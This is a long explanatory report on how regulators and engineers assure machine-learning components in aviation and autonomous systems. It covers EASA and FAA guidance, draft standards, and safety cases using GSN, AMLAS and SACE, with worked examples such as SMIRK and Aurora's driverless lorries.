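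Suppose a company is developing a camera system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. The main objectives, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise them, might apply like this:

| Step | What the company does | What EASA asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Specifies daylight, heights below 10,000 feet and visibility of at least 5 kilometres | A description of the conditions in which the system will work |
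| Data | Collects and labels pictures, then divides them into sets for training, tuning and testing | Clear standards for the data, and a check that the data meet them (DM-07 and DM-08) |
| Training | Trains the network and records the software and settings | Suitable measures of performance (LM-02) and a record of the training environment (LM-03) |
| Model verification | Tests the network on pictures that played no part in its development | Results on independent data (LM-05) and a numerical limit on the error to expect with new inputs (LM-04) |
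| Implementation | Converts the network to run on the aircraft's computer | Evidence that the conversion doesn't make it worse (LM-06) |
| Integration | Checks the warnings in flight against the original requirements | The existing standards for systems, software and hardware |

DO-178C calls for a link between requirements and code, but EASA can't apply this to a neural network because the network's weights don't correspond to requirements. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that the agency treats the stated conditions as a "proxy" for that link. If the system misses an aircraft, an investigator can establish that the flight was in daylight, below 10,000 feet and in clear air, which shows that the system should have worked but not why it failed.

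EASA also wants explanations for two audiences. A pilot needs a useful explanation in time to act on it, which might be a box around the other aircraft. Engineers and accident investigators need much more detail, so the system has to record data about its operation.

### Putting a number on new pictures

LM-04, the objective on new inputs, is probably the hardest to meet for a large network. One way to get a number is from a test. If the test pictures are independent and have the same mix of situations as real flights, then with probability 1 − *δ*:

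```
true error ≤ test error + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )
```

Here *n* is the number of test pictures. With 10,000 pictures and 95% confidence, the second term is 1.2 percentage points, so a detector that gets 1% of the test wrong has a true error of at most 2.2%. Reducing that term to 0.1 percentage points takes about 1.5 million pictures. Tighter formulas exist, but they depend on the same assumption about the mix of situations.

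Another approach uses the network's complexity. If training could have produced any of *N* different networks, the limit based on *n* training pictures is:

```
true error ≤ training error + √( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )
```

A network with 1,000 weights, each stored in 8 bits, has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. With a million training pictures, the margin is about 5 percentage points, which may be useful. If the network has a million weights instead, the margin is 167 points, which is worthless because no error rate can exceed 100%. EASA's research project on machine-learning approval, MLEAP, has looked for more practical methods. For now, Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine theory with a lot of varied testing.

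### Guidance first, rules later

EASA publishes its objectives in concept papers, which aren't law. EASA acknowledged in the second paper, from March 2024, that the objectives were not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". The agency can still apply them to a particular aircraft through a special condition, an extra requirement for a feature that the ordinary rules don't cover. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. A background note with CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* gave early 2026 as a possible approval date for a system that detects other aircraft.

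EASA took the first step towards binding rules on 10 November 2025 with a draft called NPA 2025-07. It proposes general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics at Levels 1 and 2. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that the draft also allows "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

EASA promised a second proposal in 2026 to build the general framework into the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's terms of reference for this work cover a wide range of regulations, including those on pilots' licences, air traffic control, airports, drone traffic and information security. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. By 10 September, EASA had neither responded to them nor published the second proposal.

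The concept papers have developed faster than the rules. On 3 June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 03, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3. Symbolic AI draws conclusions from explicit facts and rules instead of learning from examples. EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that the paper also covers large language models, but allows ready-made ones only in less critical uses after careful evaluation.

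For Level 3, the paper describes two replacements for a pilot who watches continuously. Under "remote oversight", a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. Under "delegated oversight", a separate system does the watching. This system resembles a run-time monitor, but to replace an attentive pilot it may need a learned component of its own, which would make it much harder to verify.

Proposed Issue 03 would also let EASA lower an AI system's design assurance level by one step, and so require less evidence from the applicant, if the system makes flying safer overall. This would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, and the level could not fall below a fixed minimum. For ordinary software, moving from level B to C removes only seven of 69 DO-178C objectives, while moving from C to D removes 36 of 62, so how much less evidence an applicant needs would depend on where that minimum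 is set.

There is a reasonable case for this. A camera that spots other aircraft that pilots would have missed could save lives even if it sometimes fails, and a costly approval might keep it off small aircraft. But the applicant has to estimate the benefit before the system has flown much, and optimistic estimates would lead to a lighter review. EASA plans to have a special board judge these claims.

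### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" AI, including risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. These requirements apply to aircraft indirectly, because Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's main aviation law to bring them into aviation rules. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 partly for this purpose. A maker of cockpit equipment should therefore meet the requirements through EASA's approval process.

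The EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The delay gives EASA more time, as its comments and second proposal were still outstanding in September. It also eases another of Bezzecchi and colleagues' worries, that the industry's technical standard would arrive too late to support the rules.

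Existing aviation law still applies during the delay, so no one can install unapproved AI in an airliner. But applicants may have to negotiate special conditions for longer, without knowing exactly what the final rules will require.

### Can an inspector check ethics?

EASA includes ethics in its assessment of an AI system, alongside safety and security. David Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, slides from November 2025, lists eight objectives. One is to carry out the assessment at all, and the others cover particular concerns. An inspector could check some of them much more easily than others:

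| Concern | What an inspector could check | What is harder to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | What the system records, who can read it and when the operator deletes it | Whether crews feel free to refuse |
| Unfair bias | Error rates for different groups, such as pilots with different accents | Which groups to compare, and how large a gap is acceptable |
| Environmental impact | Energy for training and use, and changes in fuel consumption | Whether cheaper flights lead to more flying |
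| New skills | Whether a training course exists and people pass it | Whether the course covers what they will need |
| Loss of existing skills | Whether the operator has a plan to keep them up | How much skill people will lose over ten years |
| Human attachment | Features designed to encourage it | Whether a user's trust has become unhealthy |
| Impact on society | Whether the applicant consulted the people affected | Almost everything else |

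The requirements on personal data and bias come closest to being testable. For example, an applicant could promise that a speech system will misunderstand no more than 3% of radio calls from any group of pilots, and an inspector could test that with recordings. Pilots' loss of skill develops too slowly to test before approval. Once the system is in use, an airline could measure the loss by testing pilots in a simulator without the AI every year and comparing their results.

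Much of this assessment therefore constrains the design process more than the machine. An inspector can confirm that someone considered the effects on society, but not that they reached a good answer. Waller's slides also show EASA moving the topic of over-reliance from ethics to human factors, which makes sense because human-factors specialists can watch how pilots respond when the system is wrong.

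EASA also surveyed aviation professionals in 2024 and 2025. Money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?* reports that they accepted AI for analysis and assistance but wanted clear rules on responsibility and on human intervention in important decisions. Airport Industry-News' *EASA releases research survey on AI ethics in aviation* reports that most respondents called for strong regulation by EASA and national authorities, and that respondents worried about losing skills.

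According to CAPA's background note, 66.7% of respondents rejected at least one AI scenario. They may have been less hostile to AI than that sounds. If a survey had five scenarios and each respondent had an independent 20% chance of rejecting each one, about 67% would reject at least one, even though 80% would accept any given scenario.

EASA has planned a similar survey of the public. Money.ro reports that it will cover drones that land themselves and airliners that taxi without a pilot's help. EASA intends to use the answers when it revises its guidance, but they won't determine whether it approves a system.

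### A small network in an American cockpit

The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024, after two years of meetings with companies. Its principles include using existing approval methods unless they are clearly inadequate and starting with functions that can do little harm. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in operation. Its first approvals will cover only learned AI.

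Where the existing methods don't fit, the FAA and the applicant agree on new ones in an "issue paper". Collins Aerospace used this process for a system that recommends cruising altitudes. The most fuel-efficient altitude depends on the airliner's weight and the weather. Collins used a small neural network to replace a calculation that needed a lot of computing power.

Collins chose this function as a low-risk trial. The pilot decides whether to follow each recommendation, so the function is level D. The company gave the FAA test results and descriptions of the network, its operating conditions, its data and its training. The FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how such evidence can satisfy the regulations for several kinds of equipment. The FAA didn't relax the requirements, even though the network was only a small part of the software.

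Darren Cofer, one of the paper's three authors, works for Collins, so the paper is partly the applicant's account. It does show that a network can get through the existing process. But this network replaced a calculation rather than a human skill. Collins could presumably run the original algorithm to get a reference answer for any flight, which would give it plenty of labelled examples and a specification independent of those examples. Developers of a camera system lack that advantage, because there is no formula for identifying an aircraft in a picture.

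The low level also depends on the pilots catching the network's mistakes. For example, the network might recommend an altitude that the aircraft is too heavy to hold safely. This mistake is minor if the crew notice it, but they might not if years of good advice have taught them to accept every suggestion. Boeing made a similar assumption about pilots' reactions when it classified MCAS. EASA warns that placing a person "in the loop" isn't enough, and wants evidence that the human role is realistic.

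In meetings with companies, the FAA has described six properties that applicants should turn into requirements and then support with evidence. For a cruising-altitude adviser, they might look like this, with invented figures:

| Property | What it means | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the outputs match the expected ones in the development data | The network is within 200 feet of the original calculation on average |
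| Behaviour | What the network does inside its stated conditions, and outside them | It recommends a safe height for normal weights and gives no advice for impossible ones |
| Expected error | How wrong the network is likely to be in use | It is 300 feet out on average for flights kept aside for testing |
| Level of confidence | How sure the applicant is of the results | The average error is below 350 feet with 95% confidence |
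| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes slightly | One degree of air temperature moves the advice by less than 100 feet |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | The flights include every permitted range of weight, wind and temperature |

This kind of evidence is weak where it relies on averages, because they can hide large errors. An adviser with an average error of 300 feet might be exactly right on 99 flights and wrong by 30,000 feet on the hundredth. For a function that could hurt someone, the applicant would also need a limit on the worst errors.

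### A shared standard, still in draft

Aircraft makers sell to both markets, so they would prefer one method that both agencies accept, as they have for software in DO-178C. The joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been writing one for machine learning, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. The standard's first issue covers only frozen models trained by supervised learning, and only at levels C and D. It omits levels A and B because the committee, which includes the regulators, has not agreed on guidance for them.

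The draft uses the same W-shaped process as EASA. It adds a layer between ARP4754B, which covers the whole aircraft, and the software and hardware standards. This layer applies to the "machine learning constituent", which consists of one or more models and the programs that prepare their inputs and process their outputs. Engineers then implement the constituent under DO-178C or DO-254 as usual. They have to test the model again once it is part of the larger system, because checking the parts separately can't show that it still behaves as it did after training.

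In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the standard in mid-2026. In October 2026, the web page for EUROCAE's WG-114 committee still listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The page also gave June 2027 as the date for companion reports on use cases and on what the standard would need in order to cover reinforcement learning.

The FAA objects that the draft focuses too much on how developers work and too little on the finished model. Critics have made the same complaint about DO-178C, a standard the FAA accepts. The complaint is stronger for neural networks, because reviewers can read code but learn little from reading a network's weights, and because developers can run a network on a million examples and measure the result directly.

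But a measurement can mislead if nobody knows how the developers obtained it. Suppose a company trains 50 networks that each get 2% of pictures wrong in the long run, tests them all on the same 1,000 pictures, and submits the best. If the networks' errors are unrelated, the best one will make only about 11 mistakes, or 1.1%, by luck. Another company could submit the same figure after building a single network with a true error rate of 1.1%. An inspector would need the development records to know that the first network's true error rate is nearly twice the reported one.

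The FAA's properties and the draft standard are therefore more useful together. A company could use much of the same evidence for both, though it may still have to prepare that evidence twice. AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026) reports that the FAA and EASA agreed in June 2026 to harmonise their approval of advanced technologies. The agreement covers automated flight decks, but the agencies have not yet settled on a common method for AI.

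### What can fly now

The current approval routes suit level C or D functions that use neural networks trained by supervised learning and then frozen. A system that recommends cruising altitudes fits easily. A camera-based system that warns of other aircraft may fit if its failure would be classified as no worse than major.

EASA initially excludes learned components at levels A and B, so a network can't have sole control of a landing. It also excludes networks that keep learning in flight. EASA's proposed guidance now includes reinforcement learning, large language models and aircraft with no human in charge, but the rules for these aren't final.

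AI tools on the ground may face fewer obstacles. EASA suggests that a tool may need no approval of its own if someone independently checks everything it produces. A program that drafts a maintenance schedule could be exempt if an engineer verifies every line. If the engineer only glances at the draft, the program needs approval that matches the risk.

A run-time monitor might let a network serve a more critical function, since EASA's limit applies to the learned component itself. If a conventional, independent monitor at level A can prevent every dangerous outcome, engineers may be able to justify level C for the network. EASA won't lower the level just because the network is a small part of a larger system, so engineers would have to show that the monitor protects the aircraft.

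EASA explains the exclusion of A and B by the lack of operating experience and accepted methods. It also falls close to the limit of what anyone could measure. By the 3/*T* rule for failure-free tests, and with each aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year, the testing would take:

| Level | Allowed failures per hour | Hours needed without a failure | Aircraft needed to fly them in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
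| D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 1 |
| C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 100 |
| B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 10,000 |
| A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 1 million |

Proposed Issue 03 would let companies collect such experience in "shadow operations". For instance, the detector could run on 100 ordinary aircraft for a year without showing pilots its warnings, while engineers compare the recorded warnings with the real traffic. That would be expensive but possible for level C. Level B would take 10,000 aircraft, and the company would have to start again whenever it retrained the network.

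## How is the case for deployment argued and challenged?

Aviation regulators have begun to list the evidence they want for learned components. The maker of a pavement delivery robot has no such list, so it has to argue that its mix of tests, proofs and monitors is enough. Engineers set out that argument in an assurance case, called a safety case if it concerns only safety.

Britain adopted safety cases for its offshore oil industry after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, as Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) recount in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*. Lenton, in *Safe use of AI on the edge*, describes British guidance that applies the method to AI, advising senior managers on building assurance cases for its use in safety-related systems.

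### A small case for a delivery robot

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which the University of York developed in the 1990s. A "goal" is a claim, and a "strategy" is how smaller claims support a larger one. A "solution" points to evidence. "Context" states where the claim applies, and an "assumption" is a statement the argument relies on without proof.

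Suppose a company wants its robot to carry parcels along the pavements of one town. With invented figures, its case might look like this:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Main goal | The robot yields to pedestrians before it can hit them |
| Context | Pavements in this town, by day, at up to 1.5 m/s |
| Assumption | Pedestrians approach at no more than 2 m/s |
| Strategy | Argue that the robot detects pedestrians, orders a stop and stops in time |
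| Goal: detection | The robot detects every pedestrian within 4 metres |
| Solution | 3,000 staged encounters without a miss |
| Goal: decision | The robot orders a stop whenever it detects a pedestrian within 4 metres |
| Solution | Model checking of the decision program |
| Goal: braking | The robot stops within 1 metre of the order |
| Solution | Brake tests on wet and dry paving |

Detection is the weakest part of the case. By the 3/*T* rule, 3,000 encounters without a miss support a claim that the robot misses at most one pedestrian in 1,000. If the robot meets 500 pedestrians a day, that still allows a miss every two days. Neither the proof about the decision program nor better brakes would protect a pedestrian the robot never detected. The company would do better to add a second sensor that doesn't rely on the camera.

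The assumption also needs checking. If the robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 2 m/s², it needs 0.95 seconds and about 0.9 metres to stop. A pedestrian walking towards it at 2 m/s covers 1.9 metres in that time, so 4 metres is plenty. A child running at 4 m/s covers 3.8 metres, so the two would collide before the robot stopped. The argument wouldn't cover this case even if all its evidence were sound.

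### From one component to the whole machine

York's method for learned components is called AMLAS. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages, each ending with a GSN template that the developers fill in. For the delivery robot, the stages might involve the following:

| Stage | What the company does |
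|---|---|
| Scope | Assigns the detection of pedestrians to the neural network |
| Requirements | Turns "detect" into measurable limits on misses and errors of position |
| Data | Collects pictures that match those requirements and checks the labels |
| Learning | Trains the network and justifies its choice of model |
| Verification | Tests the network on pictures that had no influence on training |
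| Deployment | Tests the network inside the robot and records how it goes wrong |

AMLAS explicitly assumes that the safety engineers gave the component the right requirements. If the robot should detect people from 5 metres away because children may be running, a team could follow all six stages using a 4-metre requirement and still produce a dangerous robot.

The case for the whole system has to justify that assumption. York's method for this is SACE, first issued in 2022. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight stages. Developers define where the system will operate, look for hazardous scenarios and decide what safe operation means in them. They then derive requirements, justify the design, manage failures, plan for operation outside the intended conditions, and verify the result.

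Planning for operation outside those conditions is especially useful for the robot. If roadworks force it off the pavement, the company has to show that the robot would recognise the change and respond safely, because simply stopping might leave it in front of a bus.

SACE covers only work before deployment. It requires a definition of "sufficiently safe" but leaves the ethical and legal reasoning behind that definition to other guidance.

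UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case and lists topics the case must address, but it doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe tests. Developers must also keep checking their claims after launch. For example, the robot company could track missed pedestrians and reopen its case if more than one in 1,000 were missed. UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment, though the assessor need not come from an outside company.

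### A case that anyone can read

Most companies keep their safety cases private, but Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete one in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. It covers the learned component of SMIRK, an emergency-braking system they built and tested in a simulator. They believe it was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its authors. They chose easy conditions, with clear daylight, a rural road, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who had to be upright. AMLAS still required 34 documents and other pieces of evidence.

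The network sometimes mistook simple shapes, such as pyramids, for people. The team therefore added a filter that rejects pictures unlike the training data. The results on the final test pictures were:

| Measure | Limit used in the results | Network alone | Network with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
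| False detections per picture within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five pictures with at least two misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK with the filter meets all its requirements. But the written requirement for runs of five pictures allows two or more misses in only 1% of runs, not 3%. The measured rate was 2.3%, which meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. One of the limits may be a mistake, but the conclusion holds only if 3% is correct.

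The filter also affected men and women differently. The test contained about 69,000 pictures of each, and the network alone missed about 0.1% of both. With the filter, it missed 3.8% of the men and 0.13% of the women, even though the data was balanced as the team's requirements called for. SMIRK also missed 22% of partly hidden pedestrians, who made up only 0.5% of the test pictures and so barely affected the overall score.

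In 25 simulated encounters, SMIRK always braked at the first opportunity but hit the pedestrian twice. In one case, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 m/s. SMIRK's main requirement is to brake when a collision is imminent, so it can meet that requirement and still hit someone.

Outsiders can find these problems because the SMIRK team published its requirements, results and software. This is a good argument for publishing safety cases, though the team did not have to worry about competitors or legal action.

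Other researchers have adapted the approach to different machines. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) applies ideas from SACE to trains that exist only as concepts, so that developers can find out early whether a design is feasible. *ACCESS* (2024) includes a case for an underwater vehicle that uses a formal proof about the vehicle's safety controller as evidence.

### Aurora's driverless lorries

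Aurora, an American company, used a safety case to decide when to run lorries without drivers between Dallas and Houston. It reported that the case was "97% closed" at the end of October 2024 and promised not to launch until the case was finished. In May 2025, Aurora (2025) announced that it had closed the case and started driverless commercial service.

Even when the case is "closed", the lorry may have failed some tests. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* explains that if a requirement fails, the company identifies the risk and then resolves, reduces or accepts it. A board of Aurora's own senior leaders decides whether to accept a risk. Someone always has to make such decisions, but an outsider would need to know which risks the board accepted and why.

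The report also describes simulations of fatal lorry crashes on the route between 2018 and 2022. Aurora claims that its system would have prevented all 29 crashes started by a vehicle it could have been driving. Even if the simulations were accurate and the crashes were a random sample, 29 successes out of 29 would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%. The simulations also can't reveal crashes that the software might cause in situations human drivers handle easily.

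Aurora has published its general framework of claims as well as the report, which it calls a high-level guide. The report lists UL 4600 among the standards applicable to self-driving vehicles, which is weaker than claiming to comply with it. Outsiders can therefore see how Aurora organises its argument but can't check that argument as they can check SMIRK's.

### Who gains, and who carries the risk?

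A system with a convincing safety case may still leave some people worse off. Porter and colleagues therefore propose an ethics assurance argument, also written in GSN. They consider the use of a system ethically acceptable if nobody it affects could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it.

Developers first list the benefits, the remaining risks of harm and the constraints on people's autonomy. They then argue that the distribution of all three is fair. Transparency supports each step by giving people the information they need to judge the claims. Porter and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary robo-taxi service:

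| Group | Possible benefits | Possible harms | Possible constraints on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier and cheaper travel | Injury, anxiety, loss of privacy | A lone passenger at night may have to share with a drunk stag party |
| Pedestrians and residents | Cleaner air and safer streets | Injury, unwanted filming | They may have no chance to opt out |
| Human taxi drivers | None without compensation | Loss of work | They have to share the road with the robo-taxis |
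| Manufacturer and operator | Profit | Financial and legal losses, damage to their reputation | None in this example |

The deployment fails the fairness test because taxi drivers would bear only risk, which the test doesn't allow for any group. The operator might offer the drivers retraining or other work. Pedestrians who gain very little would also need a larger benefit or compensation. If the operator can't remove such problems, Porter and colleagues would not accept the deployment.

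Next, the developers check whether the service would entrench existing inequalities, for instance because wheelchair users can't get into the cars. Finally, specialists and representatives of the affected groups compare their intuitions, ethical principles and practical limits, and adjust the plan until everyone can accept it. They might require the council to publish data on air quality and reconsider the service if it doesn't improve as promised.

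Much depends on how "reasonably" is interpreted. A 60-year-old taxi driver may see a retraining course as no compensation at all, while the operator may call the driver's objection unreasonable. Porter and colleagues want strong representation for the most vulnerable groups and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep powerful interests from dominating. That would help, but somebody still has to choose the representatives. As with EASA's ethics-based assessment, it is easier for a reviewer to confirm that a consultation took place than that its result was fair.

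Porter and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how to measure many of the harms and benefits. Their robo-taxi service is hypothetical. They leave responsibility to a separate argument, and Gillespie's records of authorised power could provide evidence for it.

### When a lower total isn't enough

British safety law generally requires operators to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An operator may stop when the cost of a further precaution would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. This test works fairly well when the same people face the risk before and after, but autonomous systems can move risk from one group to another. These figures for serious injuries in a city each year are invented:

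| Group | Human taxis | Robo-taxis | Robo-taxis at lower speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Pedestrians | 40 | 50 | 35 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 55 |

Robo-taxis at normal speed cut total injuries by 30% but injure ten more pedestrians a year. Driving more slowly near pavements would prevent 15 pedestrian injuries a year. If the longer journeys cost £30 million a year, each injury prevented would cost £2 million. An operator that values preventing an injury at £200,000 could argue that a cost of ten times the benefit is grossly disproportionate, and that the risk is already as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

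Passengers would keep their faster journeys, but more pedestrians would be injured. British regulators also treat some risks to individuals as intolerable whatever the benefits, but ten extra injuries spread across a city would probably keep each pedestrian's risk well below that limit. Under the fairness test, pedestrians would have a strong case for the lower speed, because it makes them safer than they are now.

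Banning every transfer of risk would be too strict, because it could block a system that saved hundreds of passengers but slightly increased the danger to a few other people. *Ethics and the Safety of Autonomous Systems* (2018) considers risk transfer and the principle of reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and argues for discussing such ethical factors openly within the safety framework. Open discussion requires at least publishing injury figures for each group as well as the total.

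### Arguments written to confirm

In a 2011 paper on the use of safety cases in certification, Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argued that engineers who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that agrees with them. She would rather they tried to show that it was unsafe. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this confirmation bias among the common criticisms, along with poor guidance, dependence on a good regulatory culture and weak treatment of uncertainty.

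The Nimrod disaster is the best-known example of a flawed safety case. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft a few years earlier. In his 2009 review, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found the case full of errors and concluded that careful work on it would have prevented the loss. Many of the people involved had treated the case as paperwork because they assumed that the Nimrod was safe after 30 years of flying.

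Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and understandable to the people who used the aircraft. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to keep attention on what might go wrong.

Methods have changed since then. A 2021 revision of the GSN standard lets reviewers attach challenges and counter-evidence to any part of the diagram. SACE calls for separate arguments about how much confidence the key parts, such as the list of hazards, deserve. AMLAS requires a log of erroneous behaviour, and the log for SMIRK records that the system has difficulty with partly hidden pedestrians and distant children.

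These practices partly address Leveson's objection, because a recorded doubt is harder to ignore. But the developers may record only the doubts they are willing to accept. A reviewer whose job is to find flaws in the argument would be more likely to ask why a limit had changed from 1% to 3%.

### Do safety cases work, and who checks them?

There is little evidence that assurance cases reduce accidents. Britain's offshore industry adopted them after Piper Alpha, but it got a new safety regulator at about the same time, so a later fall in accidents wouldn't show which change had helped. Serious accidents are also too rare for a quick comparison between companies that use safety cases and companies that don't.

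Supporters can fairly reply that other methods, including DO-178C, also lack controlled trials. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) cites NASA reports that favour assurance cases for increasingly autonomous aircraft, but those are expert judgements, not accident statistics. Researchers could feasibly run a smaller experiment by planting known flaws in a design, giving some reviewers a safety case and others the same evidence without the argument, and counting the flaws each group finds.

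An auditor paid by the company it assesses also has a reason to avoid a harsh verdict if it wants more work. Aurora hired the inspection company TÜV SÜD in June 2024 to audit its safety management system. Over two months, the auditors read documents and interviewed staff, including the chief executive, and concluded that Aurora exceeded industry guidance. The audit is useful evidence of how Aurora manages safety, but it didn't cover the whole argument that the lorry is safe to drive itself.

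A good reputation gives auditors a reason to be honest, and few people outside the industry have the skills to replace them. Changing who pays may not be enough. The Ministry of Defence had hired the research company QinetiQ as its independent adviser on the Nimrod, and Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had failed to check BAE's work properly. An assessor also needs access to the evidence, enough time to read it and the power to delay a launch.

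### Testing the argument after an accident

If a machine has kept a record, an accident can test its safety case more severely than a reviewer can. In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder, to store what they sensed, what they decided and, where possible, why. IEEE 7001, a transparency standard approved in 2021, sets levels of transparency for different groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. A developer can choose a level for each group, and an assessor can check whether the system reaches it.

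If the delivery robot hit someone, investigators could compare its log with the company's argument:

| What the log contains | Part of the case in doubt |
|---|---|
| The camera picture contains a person, but the network labelled them a bin | Detection |
| The network reported a person, but the robot didn't order a stop | The decision program, or the model used in its proof |
| The robot ordered a stop but slid for 2 metres | Braking |
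| Everything worked, but the person approached at 4 m/s | The assumption about walking speed |

Investigators did similar work after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found from the car's data that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. But it kept changing its classification of her, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Video from inside the car showed that the operator, who was supposed to supervise the system, had been looking away from the road. Without these records, investigators might have blamed the darkness or the sensors.

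To be useful, the delivery robot's log has to include the camera pictures as well as the network's labels, because a pedestrian the network missed would leave no trace in the labels. Those pictures show people who never agreed to be filmed, and the company may be the only one able to read them. The robot could overwrite them after a few minutes unless it detects a collision or a sudden stop. But it would then lose the pictures of a pedestrian who jumped out of its way, and that near miss could have exposed the weak link before anyone got hurt.
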